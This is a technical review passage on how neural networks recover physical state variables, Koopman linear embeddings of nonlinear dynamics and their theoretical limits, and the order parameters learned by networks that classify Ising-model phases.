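Sparsity, a preference for equations with few terms, also narrows the choice of variables. The pendulum's textbook law has two terms, while the version with w has five once multiplied out. Luan, Liu and Sun (2021), in *Uncovering Closed-form Governing Equations of Nonlinear Dynamics from Videos*, built equations from a library of candidate terms and kept only a few. However, their network could convert an object's pixel position into a physical position only by scaling and shifting it, so the familiar coordinates were largely built in. Tolle and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Zhang and Xie that leaves only scaling undetermined, but it requires a known standard form for the dynamics and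 external inputs that each act on few variables.

A law can have fewer terms when it is written in less familiar variables. For example, the first section's description of the spring by a fixed r and a steadily growing φ has a single constant term, fewer than the textbook law.

A known symmetry excludes some changes of variables but permits others. A pendulum's law stays the same if we reverse the signs of both θ and ω, as in a mirror. Requiring the latent variables to reverse their signs too excludes w = ω + θ², since θ² keeps its sign, but allows w = ω + θ³.

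### Known variables with an unknown law

Even a researcher who knows the right variables may be unable to determine the law. The spring in the first section, released from rest at x = 1, has an energy E = ½p² + 2x² that always equals 2. A recording of its motion fits ṗ = −4x, but it fits

ṗ = −4x + (E − 2)x

equally well, because the added term is zero throughout. The two laws disagree about every motion with a different energy.

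Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that this problem affects every system with a conserved quantity, if both the law and the quantity may be any analytic function (one with a convergent power series around each point). No finite number of recordings removes it. For example, if the recordings have energies of 2 and 3, one can add (E − 2)(E − 3)x to the law without changing its fit to the data, because the term is zero at both energies.

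Some chaotic systems do not have this problem. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that a single trajectory determines the law of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection with three variables. The trajectory approaches a set with a dimension of about 2.06, and any dimension above 2 is large enough to exclude other analytic laws. A frictionless double pendulum can also be chaotic, but it conserves energy, so their theorem rules out recovering its law from one trajectory.

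Prior knowledge can restore uniqueness. Shumaylov and colleagues show that a single trajectory determines the law of a simple oscillator if one knows a conservation law and considers only laws whose matrix of derivatives is antisymmetric. In a plane, such laws describe only steady rotation and drift and have three adjustable numbers, so this restriction alone rules out most alternatives.

*Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves that the equations are identifiable when every state variable is observed, because each variable's rate of change is then known too. The equations are not identifiable if even one variable is hidden.

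### Counting state variables from video

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find both the number of state variables and the variables themselves from video. They first trained a network to predict the next frames through a large set of latent variables. They then estimated how many dimensions the latent states occupied. Their preferred estimator, the Levina-Bickel algorithm, uses the fact that the number of points within a given distance of another point grows faster with that distance when the data have more dimensions. They then trained another network to compress the latent states into the estimated number of variables.

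For six systems with a known answer, Chen and colleagues compared this estimator with four others:

| System | True number | Levina-Bickel estimate | Range of other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moving in a circle | 2 | 2.19 | 2.66–6.33 |
| Spiral wave in a reacting fluid | 2 | 2.16 | 2.34–3.08 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.00–2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.33–5.00 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy with two arms) | 4 | 4.89 | 3.15–4.80 |
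| Double pendulum with an elastic arm | 6 | 5.34 | 4.00–5.15 |

Rounding the preferred estimates to the nearest whole number gives the right answer for only the three simplest systems. For the elastic pendulum, the researchers analysed a network with six variables, although the estimate of 5.34 rounds to five. The method thus gives a useful approximate count, but knowing the right answers may have helped the researchers settle on the exact number. Counts for systems without a known answer are harder to check. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported 8 variables for an "air dancer" (a fabric figure above a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire.

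People could interpret only some of the variables. For the rigid double pendulum, two of the four corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables each time, but the variables were different.

This pattern is expected given the identifiability problem, since nothing in the training favoured separate angles and velocities. The familiar quantities could still be partly recovered from the variables in combination. For the elastic pendulum, Chen and colleagues trained a model to recover the angles of the two arms from all six variables, with errors of about 8° and 14°.

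### What smoothness adds

The variables in that work could jump between frames even when the system moved smoothly, so a researcher could not reliably calculate their rates of change. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) added a penalty for large jumps. This penalty alone could shrink all the states into a tiny region, so they also encouraged the states to spread out. They then trained another network to learn the variables' rate of change at every state.

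This makes ordinary calculus possible. To find an equilibrium, Huang and colleagues looked for a state in which every rate of change is zero. The decoder turned that state into an image, which correctly showed the pendulum hanging straight down. They also calculated how the rates of change vary near the equilibrium. This calculation gives a matrix whose eigenvalues determine the frequencies of small swings.

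| System | True frequency | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 8.94 | 10.63 ± 1.27 |
| Single pendulum | 5.43 | 5.16 ± 0.29 |
| Double pendulum, faster swing | 14.01 | 16.15 ± 2.30 |
| Double pendulum, slower swing | 6.40 | 6.88 ± 0.87 |

The errors range from about 5% to 19%. No one had to know what the variables meant, because a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves the eigenvalues at an equilibrium unchanged. For example, the first section described a spring by a = x + p and b = x − p. The table of coefficients in that law has rows (−1.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), while the textbook table has rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0). Both have eigenvalues of 2i and −2i, so both give a frequency of 2.

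Smooth variables can still be unfamiliar, since any smooth function of smooth variables is also smooth. *Physics informed discovery of state variables* instead constrains the variables with the structure of second-order Hamiltonian systems to make them easier to interpret, which makes the method somewhat less general.

### How SciNet found heliocentric angles

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) obtained more familiar variables in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*. They gave a network called SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict these directions up to 50 weeks ahead. Although the data did not include the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the network's two latent variables were linear combinations of these angles.

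The set-up strongly favoured this result. The simulated planets moved in circles at constant speed, so their heliocentric angles grew steadily, and the researchers allowed the latent variables to change only by a fixed amount each week. The direction of Mars as seen from Earth can't change that way, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The researchers also fixed the number of latent variables at two. But nothing in the set-up favoured giving each planet its own variable, since any linear combination of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily.

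In another test, SciNet received recordings of a damped oscillator. It stored the stiffness in one latent variable and the damping in another, and left a third unused. Iten and colleagues had varied stiffness and damping independently while keeping the mass and starting position fixed, and training encouraged independent latent variables. If the stiffer oscillators had also had more damping, training would have pushed less strongly towards storing the two quantities separately. Independence can't be the whole explanation, because swirling the two latent variables together would also have kept them independent. The training method probably also favoured simple encodings.

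In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) removed the requirement that latent variables grow steadily. Their network learns an encoder, a decoder and a differential equation for the variables together. To choose the number of variables, they trained networks of several sizes and kept the smallest one that did not greatly increase the error. This gave two variables for the planets, two for a body moving under gravity, two for a quantum particle and four for a silver atom with spin in a magnetic field. In each case, the latent variables were close to linear combinations of the textbook ones.

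For the body under gravity, the combinations involved its distance r from the centre and ṙ, the rate at which r changes. This is a modest discovery, because r was the quantity the network had to predict. All the simulated bodies also started at the same speed, so their states at any one moment formed a single curve. A linear fit along a curve is a weaker test than one over a whole region of states.

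The quantum particle is a better test because the data contained only the probability density ρ, which equals ψ² for the real wave functions ψ in this experiment. The network nevertheless found combinations of ψ and its slope ψ′, possibly because ρ and its slope, 2ψψ′, are poor state variables. Both are zero wherever ψ crosses zero, so they don't determine how steeply the density rises again.

Li and colleagues then added the assumption that the equations were second-order, as most equations in physics are. This separated r from ṙ and ψ from ψ′, but it did not separate the four variables of the atom with spin.

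### Numbers, names and scales

Data can often determine the number of state variables, because a smooth, invertible change of variables cannot alter it. Without the smoothness requirement, a single latent variable could hold the pendulum's whole state by interleaving digits, so that an angle of 0.12 and an angular velocity of 0.34 became 0.1324, but no smooth decoder could undo this. Iten and colleagues prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latent variables as there are independent ways for the data to vary and affect the answers.

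The count still depends on which motions the data include. If every recording of a frictionless pendulum had the same energy, its states would form a single loop, and a correct estimate would be one variable instead of two. The shape of the state space also matters. The states of a single quantum bit form the surface of a sphere, which has two dimensions, but a continuous encoder cannot give every point on a sphere its own pair of numbers. SciNet's predictions for this system improved slightly with a third latent variable.

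Data usually do not determine the names or scales of a network's variables. If an encoder doubles the angle and the decoder halves it, every predicted frame stays the same. Interventions and changes of regime can rule out encodings that mix the variables, but they still do not determine the variables' order or scale. To call a latent variable "the angle in degrees", a researcher has to compare it with a measured angle.

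## Can a linear model in many dimensions hold a nonlinear law?

Since data usually leave the choice of state variables open, researchers can look for variables that make the law easier to use. Linear laws, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables with fixed weights, are the easiest. The matrix exponential, which Kantamneni and colleagues looked for in transformers, solves every linear law, while most nonlinear laws can't be solved with a formula. The spring's law, ẋ = p and ṗ = −4x, is already linear, but the pendulum's is not, because it contains sin θ. Some nonlinear laws become exactly linear when one adds variables.

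### The Koopman operator

In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman found a way to describe any motion linearly, by following functions of the state, such as x, x² or the energy, instead of the state itself. Let F be the rule that advances the state by one time step. The Koopman operator K turns a function g into the function that gives the value of g one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

Suppose the rule is next x = x². The operator turns the function x into x² and x³ into x⁶. It turns 2x + 5x³ into 2x² + 5x⁶, which is the same combination of the two results. This property makes the operator linear, and it holds however nonlinear F is. The drawback is that there are infinitely many independent functions of the state, so the operator amounts to a table with infinitely many rows and columns.

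An eigenfunction is a function that the operator only multiplies by a number. In continuous time, an eigenfunction ψ obeys ψ̇ = λψ, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The function decays if λ is negative and oscillates if λ is imaginary. For the spring, 2x − ip is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2i. Its magnitude is the constant r from the first section, and its angle is φ, which grows at a rate of 2. The operator's spectrum includes its eigenvalues and may also contain continuous ranges of values.

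A nonlinear law has a finite linear form if some finite list of functions of the state determines the state and is closed, meaning that each function's rate of change is a weighted sum of functions on the list.

### A worked example with three variables

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, study the law

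ẋ = μx and ẏ = λ(y − x²).

With μ = −0.05 and λ = −1, x dies away slowly while y moves quickly towards the neighbourhood of the parabola y = x². The x² makes the law nonlinear. Now add a third variable, z = x². By the chain rule, ż = 2xẋ = 2μx² = 2μz, so the law becomes

ẋ = −0.05x, ẏ = −y + z and ż = −0.1z.

This is linear, and nothing in it is approximate.

The variable x is already an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue −0.05. To find another, try ψ = y − bx². Its rate of change is

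ψ̇ = −y + x² + 0.1bx² = −[y − (1 + 0.1b)x²].

This equals −ψ if 1 + 0.1b = b, which gives b = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The function y − 1.11x² is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1, and the whole law reduces to two separate decays:

ẋ = −0.05x and ψ̇ = −ψ.

If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 0, ψ starts at −1.11. After one unit of time, x is 0.951 and ψ is −0.409, so y = ψ + 1.11x² = 0.597. Solving the original equations gives the same value.

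### Where the nonlinearity goes

The pair (x, ψ) contains the same information as (x, y), since y = ψ + 1.11x². The change of variables is a conjugacy, like the pendulum's change from ω to w in the previous section. The x² term is now in the change of variables instead of the law, so the two decay rates alone give no hint of a parabola.

A linear probe could miss it too. Suppose a network stored x and ψ. If the test states had x and y spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, a linear probe for y would have an R² of 0.92. If they were spread between −2 and 2, the R² would fall to 0.43, although x and ψ would still determine y exactly.

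The three-variable version raises a different problem, because most of its states have no counterpart in the original system. The state (1, 0, 5), for example, violates z = x². A trajectory that starts with z = x² preserves that equality, since z and x² shrink at the same rate, but an outside disturbance can break it. If a push u acts on x, so that ẋ = μx + u, then z must follow ż = 2μz + 2xu to stay equal to x². Brunton and colleagues point out that the last term is not linear. Similarly, a researcher who changes x from 1 to 2 inside a network must also change z from 1 to 4, or y will approach the wrong parabola.

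A push on y doesn't cause this problem, and the linear form is useful in that case. For a related example with an unstable y, Brunton and colleagues designed a controller from the three-variable law. Its control cost was about a third of that of a controller based on the usual straight-line approximation near the equilibrium.

The linear version is also not unique. The product of two eigenfunctions is another eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the sum of theirs, so xψ decays at a rate of 1.05. Networks with two, three or ten variables could all hold this law, and similarity measures that compare Koopman models should allow for these different numbers of variables.

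### Why most lists never close

One way to look for a closed list is to differentiate the state variables repeatedly. In the example above, the second derivative of y is −1.1ẏ − 0.1y, a weighted sum of ẏ and y, so no further derivatives of y are needed. *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) reviews work on this and related conditions dating back to 1986.

For most systems, the search does not end. *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) gives the example ẋ = x² − 1. The rate of change of x² is 2x³ − 2x, so the list must include x³, whose rate of change requires x⁴, and so on. Cutting the list short means replacing the missing function with the closest combination of the remaining ones, which *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) describes as a projection. With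 a list of 1, x and x², the best replacement for x³ between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.15x. At x = −2, outside that range, this gives −0.3, while the true value is −8.

Although the powers of x fail, the single variable (x + 1)/(x − 1) gives an exact linear version of the law for every x below 1, where it decays at a constant rate of 2. But such functions are hard to find. According to *On Lie-Algebraic Conditions for Finite-Dimensional Koopman Bilinear Embeddings of Control-Affine Systems* (2026), proofs that a linear version exists often do not construct it. *Exact Finite Koopman Embedding of Block-Oriented Polynomial Systems* (2025) adds that engineers usually settle for an approximation and choose the number of variables by rule of thumb.

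### Autoencoders that learn the variables

Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained a network to find the variables. Like the video networks in the previous section, theirs has an encoder and a decoder, but the part that advances the latent variables in time is a matrix. Training penalises three kinds of error:

- The decoder fails to recover the state that the encoder received.
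- The matrix, applied once or many times, fails to match the encoding of the true later state.
- The decoded prediction differs from the true later state.

The second penalty alone would be useless, because an encoder could satisfy it perfectly by giving every state the same code. The first penalty rules this out.

Lusch and colleagues tested the method on the three-variable example, with x and y starting between −0.5 and 0.5. As expected from the calculation above, one of the network's two latent variables was a linear function and the other was quadratic. The network also learned the correct eigenvalues.

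The frictionless pendulum, ẍ = −sin x, is harder because wide swings take longer than narrow ones. Its frequency falls continuously from 1 for tiny swings to about 0.39 at the highest energy in the data. This range of frequencies is a continuous spectrum. A fixed matrix of finite size can produce only a finite number of frequencies, so no such matrix can describe all the swings exactly.

Lusch and colleagues therefore let the matrix vary. A small auxiliary network takes y₁² + y₂², the squared distance of the latent point (y₁, y₂) from the origin, and outputs a frequency ω. The matrix then rotates the point by an angle of ωΔt. Each swing becomes a circle whose radius depends on the energy. The learned frequency fell from about 0.95 on the smallest circles to about 0.4 on the largest, close to the exact values. Predictions became inaccurate sooner at high energies.

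This law is no longer linear, since doubling y₁ and y₂ changes the speed of rotation. It resembles the first section's description of the spring by r and φ, except that how fast the angle grows now depends on the radius. Physicists have long used such variables, called action-angle variables. The network's form is a legitimate way to write the pendulum's law, even though it doesn't achieve the original aim of using a single fixed matrix.

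### How accurate are newer models?

Friction makes the pendulum easier to describe linearly, because every swing ends at the same resting point and an exact linear version exists for all the states that end up there. In *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, Moore, Mann and Chen (2024) trained autoencoders with a fixed matrix on a damped pendulum and several other systems. The encoder received a short history of measurements. Gradually lengthening the forecasts during training reduced the error of long forecasts by a factor of nearly 100 compared with training at a fixed length.

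| System | Original variables | Variables in the linear model | Variables in earlier linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 2 | 3 | – |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator (a particle with two resting points) | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of a nerve cell | 4 | 3 | – |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, repeating motion | 40 | 14 | – |

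For a real double pendulum, which moves chaotically, adding variables made little difference to the error. Chaotic motion typically has a continuous spectrum and, unlike the motion of a single pendulum, can't be described by one frequency for each energy.

*KoopGen* (Su, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the matrix vary with the state, by blending several learned matrices. Some of these only rotate the latent variables, which suits motion that conserves energy, and others only stretch or shrink them. The researchers used simulated data to compare their network with that of Lusch and colleagues and with an older one that uses a fixed matrix. On a chaotic version of Lorenz-96 with 36 variables, the new network and that of Lusch and colleagues were both accurate at first, but the new one was clearly better after 20 steps. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves,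 all three did well over short periods. After about 30 steps the errors of the two older networks grew rapidly, while those of the new one grew much more slowly until the test ended at 50 steps.

Su and colleagues overstate their result for the Lorenz system, the three-variable convection model from the previous section, when they call it a faithful linearisation. Their rule has the form next z = K(z)z, where K depends on z, and any smooth rule that leaves zero in place can take this form. For example, next x = x² can be written as next x = (x) · x. Good forecasts from such a network therefore do not show that it has found a linear law.

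Long forecasts can also fail because the latent variables drift to values that correspond to no real state, as when z stops matching x² in the three-variable example. *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) introduces a network that detects this drift, then decodes the prediction and encodes it again, which would reset z to x² in the example. The network also corrects each step using a memory of recent latent values. Together these changes reduced the build-up of error on the Duffing oscillator and two models of gene circuits. The need for these corrections suggests that the learned variables did not follow the linear law exactly.

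### Systems with several resting states

The variable (x + 1)/(x − 1) is undefined at x = 1, the second equilibrium of ẋ = x² − 1. For years, researchers disagreed about whether a system with several separate equilibria can have a finite-dimensional linear version. Brunton and colleagues argued that it cannot, at least if the linear version includes the original state variables.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag identified conditions under which the obstacle is real. Their theorem concerns limit sets. A limit set contains the states that a trajectory approaches again and again as time goes on, such as an equilibrium, a repeating loop or a chaotic attractor. Consider a connected region that no trajectory leaves, and suppose that it meets two conditions:

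- Every trajectory stays within a closed and bounded part of the region.
- The region contains at least two limit sets, and one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.

Then any continuous encoder that makes the law linear, with any finite number of variables, must give all the limit sets the same code, so no decoder can recover the state from the code.

The Duffing oscillator shows why. It describes a particle with friction that can come to rest at x = 1 or x = −1:

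ẋ = v and v̇ = −0.5v − x(x² − 1).

Two nearly identical starting states can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between those that end at 1 and those that end at −1. A continuous encoder gives them nearly identical codes. Under a linear law, the difference between two solutions is itself a solution, and if all solutions stay bounded, a small difference stays small forever. The two codes must therefore still be close when the particles have come to rest at 1 and −1. Since the starting states can be arbitrarily close, the two resting points must have the same code.

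The theorem also rules out an exact linear version of the Van der Pol oscillator on the whole plane and of the Lorenz system on a region that contains all its limit sets. Liu, Ozay and Sontag extend the result to learned models. If a continuous encoder gives two limit sets different codes, no matrix will fit its outputs perfectly once the data cover the region densely enough and are sampled at short enough intervals.

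Moore and colleagues' six-variable Duffing model nevertheless predicted the correct resting point in their examples. One of its modes stays almost constant in time and has different values for starting states that settle at different resting points. An exact version of this mode would jump at the boundary between the two groups of states. A continuous network's output can only change steeply there, so some starting states near the boundary must get the wrong value.

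### Counterexamples

Two equilibria do not always rule out an exact linear version. Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), in *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, give the example of a sphere that rotates about its axis. The two poles stay still, and every other point moves in a circle. In ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, with a suitable unit of time, the law is

ẋ = −y, ẏ = x and ż = 0,

which is linear. The theorem of Liu, Ozay and Sontag does not apply because each circle of latitude is a separate limit set, and there are too many circles to number.

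Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed examples on a plane. They started from the linear law ẋ = y, ẏ = x and ż = 0, which has a whole line of equilibria at x = y = 0. They then constructed a curved surface, made up of complete trajectories, that meets this line at only two points. Flattening the surface gives a plane with a nonlinear law and two equilibria. The theorem does not apply here because some trajectories run off to infinity. They also found a version that includes the original state variables, which uses 20 variables for two equilibria, and proved that similar systems exist for any finite number of equilibria. These examples refute the general claim by Brunton and colleagues.

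They do not help with the Duffing oscillator. Kvalheim and Arathoon prove that a connected system has no continuous, invertible linear version if it contains a closed and bounded attractor that does not attract every state. Each of the particle's two resting points is such an attractor.

Excluding the problematic states can make an exact linear model possible again. Liu, Ozay and Sontag describe a system in which every state except the origin spirals towards a circle of radius 1. If r is the distance from the origin and α is the angle, the variables cos α, sin α and 1/r² − 1 obey a linear law everywhere except at the origin, where the last variable becomes infinite. Another approach is to build a separate linear model for each region and join them. Nandanoori, Sinha and Yeung (2021), in *Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Methods for Phase Space Learning and Analysis*, did this for a gene circuit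 with two stable states. The theorem need not apply to a joined model, because the encoder may jump at the boundary between regions.

### Same law or limited fit?

A linear model expresses the same law as a nonlinear one over a region if its encoder is invertible there and its variables obey the linear equations at every state in that region. The two-decay version of the worked example meets both conditions everywhere, and the variable (x + 1)/(x − 1) meets them below x = 1.

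An approximate model needs limits on time as well as on region. For small swings of a pendulum, physicists often replace sin x with x, giving a linear law with frequency 1. For swings of 30° to each side, the true frequency is 0.983. The linear model is a good approximation for a few swings, but it is a tenth of a cycle ahead after about six and half a cycle ahead after about 29, when it puts the pendulum on the wrong side. The linear law is that of a spring, so it has no upright equilibrium and its frequency does not depend on the energy.

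Average forecast error can't always reveal this difference. The theorem rules out an exact continuous model of the Duffing oscillator of any finite size, yet in Moore and colleagues' tests the error stopped falling at six variables, as it might if six were exactly enough. Few test trajectories may have started close enough to the boundary between resting points to expose the failure. A better test would concentrate on states where theory predicts the model will fail, such as those near such a boundary or, for the pendulum, swings that almost reach the top.

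## What do networks that classify phases of matter learn?

The networks in the earlier sections predicted how a system would move. Other networks sort snapshots of matter into phases, such as the magnetised and unmagnetised states of iron. For many materials, physicists already know an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases, so researchers can check whether a network has learned it and in what form.

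### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. It consists of spins on a grid, each of which is +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins contribute −1 to the energy if they agree and +1 if they differ, so

E = −Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. At temperature T, the probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−E/T), in suitable units. Low temperatures therefore favour agreement between neighbours, while high temperatures allow nearly random spins.

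The order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins. On an infinite square grid, its size is

|m| = [1 − sinh⁻⁴(2/T)]^(1/8)

below a critical temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269, and zero above it. The formula gives 0.91 at T = 2 and still 0.78 at T = 2.2, so most of the fall to zero happens very close to the transition. The sign of m can be positive or negative, because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

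### Finding the transition from labelled snapshots

In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained a network on simulated spin configurations, labelled only by whether each came from above or below the critical temperature. The network had one layer of 100 hidden units, each connected to every spin. It classified 94% of new configurations correctly on a 10 × 10 grid and 99% on a 40 × 40 grid.

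They located the transition by averaging the network's "low temperature" and "high temperature" outputs at each temperature and finding where the two averages cross. Repeating this on several grid sizes and extrapolating to an infinite grid gave a transition temperature of 2.266 ± 0.002. This figure is from the version published in 2017, as quoted in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality* (Kim and Kim, 2018).

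The agreement with 2.269 is not a strong test, because the training labels already depended on the critical temperature. A better test used a triangular grid, where each spin has six neighbours instead of four and the exact critical temperature is 3.641. The network trained on the square grid gave 3.636 without retraining.

Alamino (2024), in *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, made the labels less informative by training only on temperatures below 1 and above 4. The estimated transition temperature for the square grid was 2.260 ± 0.056, while the midpoint of the gap is 2.5. The network had no hidden layer, only a bias and one weight for each of its 400 spins. This simple design was sufficient because every simulation started with all spins at +1, which kept m positive in the ordered phase.

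### Two hidden units that compute the magnetisation

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the spins, adds a bias and passes the result through an S-shaped function. If all the weights are equal, the weighted sum is a multiple of m. Carrasquilla and Melko trained a network with three hidden units and found that the units' sums were close to linear functions of m.

Kim and Kim managed with two hidden units, one of which receives m and the other −m. With f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the network computes

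z = 2[f(m − μ) + f(−m − μ)] − 1

and outputs f(2Λz) as the probability that the configuration is ordered. Training sets only μ and Λ. It needs both units because m is far from zero in either direction when the spins are ordered. This network put the critical temperature at 2.267 ± 0.001, which is as accurate as the result with 100 units.

On large grids, μ approaches ln 3. Expanding z for small m then gives approximately

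z = (3/16)(m² − m₀²),

where m₀ is the magnetisation at which the network is undecided. The network has therefore learned the square of the order parameter, multiplied by a constant and shifted. The constant has no physical meaning, because Λ can absorb it.

The signs inside the network are just as arbitrary. When Alamino trained a network with two hidden units and allowed m to be negative, one unit's output was near 1 only when m was below −0.5. The other's was near 1 unless m was above 0.5, seemingly with the two phases reversed. The output layer multiplied the first by 27.8 and the second by −26.7, then added 13.0. The total is about 13 for m = 1, −14 for m = 0 and 14 for m = −1, so the classification is correct. In repeated runs, all four combinations of sign conventions appeared equally often.

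Nonlinear rescaling can cause more problems. *Machine learning in phase transition analysis of lattice quantum gravity* (2025) tests fourteen methods on a model of quantum spacetime and describes applying them as essentially a nonlinear transformation of an order parameter. A steep S-shaped function pushes most values towards 0 or 1, so it can turn one broad peak in their distribution into two, which physicists might mistake for evidence of an abrupt transition. According to the paper, such a transformation may also change how fluctuations scale with system size.

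### Decision functions that researchers can read

Kernel methods make the learned quantity easier to extract. Ponte and Melko (2017), in *Kernel methods for interpretable machine learning of order parameters*, used a support vector machine, which classifies a new configuration by comparing it with the training examples. Their comparison function, or kernel, was the square of the scalar product between the two configurations. Multiplying out the squares turns the decision function into

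d(s) = Σ Cₐᵦ sₐsᵦ + b,

where the sum runs over all pairs of spins and the sign of d gives the phase. Anyone can calculate the coefficients Cₐᵦ from the trained model. If they are all equal, the sum is a multiple of m².

Ponte and Melko found nearly equal coefficients when they penalised complexity strongly. With a weak penalty, the method instead summed the squared magnetisation of each spin's neighbourhood. The two versions were about equally accurate. Similarly, as Kim and Kim weakened the penalty on large weights in networks with 50 hidden units, the pattern of constant weights faded. Accuracy on the square grid stayed near 95%, but the estimated transition temperatures for the square and triangular grids became inconsistent.

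The method also worked when the simulation kept m at exactly zero, so that equal numbers of spins pointed each way. At low temperature, the spins in such a simulation separate into two broad bands. The learned coefficients varied with the distance between spins as a sum of two cosines, which matched an order parameter that the physicist Lei Wang had derived earlier. *Machine learning generated configurations in presence of a conserved quantity* (2020) reports that networks that only count which way most spins point fail on such data, but that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole grid, can use the shapes of clusters.

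*Learning multiple order parameters with interpretable machines* (Liu, Greitemann and Pollet, 2018) extended the approach to materials with several phases, whose order parameters are tensors instead of single numbers. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes applying it to a magnet with competing interactions, where the decision function revealed order parameters and local constraints on the spins.

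### Why a classifier may use energy instead

Energy, rather than magnetisation, is the best quantity for classifying Ising snapshots by temperature. Basu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Machine learning of Ising criticality with spin-shuffling*. At temperature T, a configuration with energy E has probability e^(−E/T)/Z(T), where Z(T) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This probability depends on the configuration only through E, so by Bayes' rule, once we know E, no other feature of the snapshot gives more information about its temperature. A classifier trained on temperature labels therefore can't do better than one that makes the best use of energy.

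Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, built a network that could use either the magnetisation m or the energy. It applies the same small subnetwork to every patch of the grid, averages the results and predicts the phase from the average. With patches of one spin, the average must be a linear function of m, because s² = 1 reduces any function of a single spin to c₀ + c₁s. With patches of two neighbouring spins, the subnetwork can also use the product s₁s₂, whose average is minus the energy per pair.

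The single-spin network's output followed |m|. The two-spin network's output followed the energy and showed no correlation with m, although the network could have used m. The two-spin network's error on new data was about 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.19 for the single-spin network and 0.69 for guessing.

Energy loses this advantage when the interactions change. Basu and colleagues trained classifiers on the ordinary Ising model away from the transition, then tested them on models in which diagonal neighbours also interact. They also shuffled the spins within each snapshot, which preserves m but destroys any relation between neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications near the transition.

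| Test data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Classifier given m | Classifier given m and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Ising model | 88.3 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| The same snapshots, shuffled | 86.3 | 80.8 | – | – |
| Equal direct and diagonal interactions | 88.3 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| Almost only diagonal interactions | 90.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 | 72.8 |

Shuffling hardly reduced the fully connected network's accuracy, so that network must have relied mainly on m. Shuffling reduced the convolutional network's accuracy more. When the interactions were almost entirely diagonal, the convolutional network and the classifier given the energy both did much worse than the fully connected network.

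Shuffling reveals little when the temperature is far from the transition. It changes the average product of neighbours to about m², which is still close to 1 for strongly ordered spins and close to 0 for disordered ones, so a classifier based on energy would still label the snapshots correctly. At T = 2.2, however, m² is 0.62 on an infinite grid, which is below the average product of 0.71 at the critical temperature. A classifier with 0.71 as its threshold would therefore wrongly call the shuffled snapshot disordered.

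Changing the grid size can reveal a different kind of error. Near the transition, m typically shrinks as L^(−1/8) on a two-dimensional grid of width L, whether square or triangular. Kim and Kim show that Λ grows as L^(1/4), which offsets the decrease in m² and explains why one network works on both grids. In three dimensions, m shrinks as about L^(−0.52). When they applied the two-dimensional network to a cubic grid, it estimated a critical temperature of 4.47, close to the accepted 4.51. But the output curves for different grid sizes no longer crossed at a single temperature, which showed that the network was using the wrong exponent.

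### A readable classifier for experimental data

A formula for the learned quantity can also correct a researcher's view of which transition a network has found. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) analyses snapshots of laser-controlled atoms that behave like spins. Its network has several branches, each of which examines patches of a different shape and averages the results. As in Wetzel and Scherzer's network, each branch can only compute a weighted sum of average spin products. Training penalises branches with large patches most, so the network tends to keep only the simplest branches it needs.

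In one experiment, changing the laser settings over six microseconds gradually drove an 8 × 8 grid of atoms towards an alternating pattern of spins. Five standard methods all gave a transition time of about 1.1 microseconds. A network trained to distinguish snapshots from before and after that time classified 99.14% of them correctly. Only one branch of the network remained active, and it checked whether the magnetisation was above or below 0.387. The five methods had detected the atoms leaving their uniform starting state. Calculations for similar grids place the transition to the alternating pattern much later, at around 2.6 to 3.2 microseconds.

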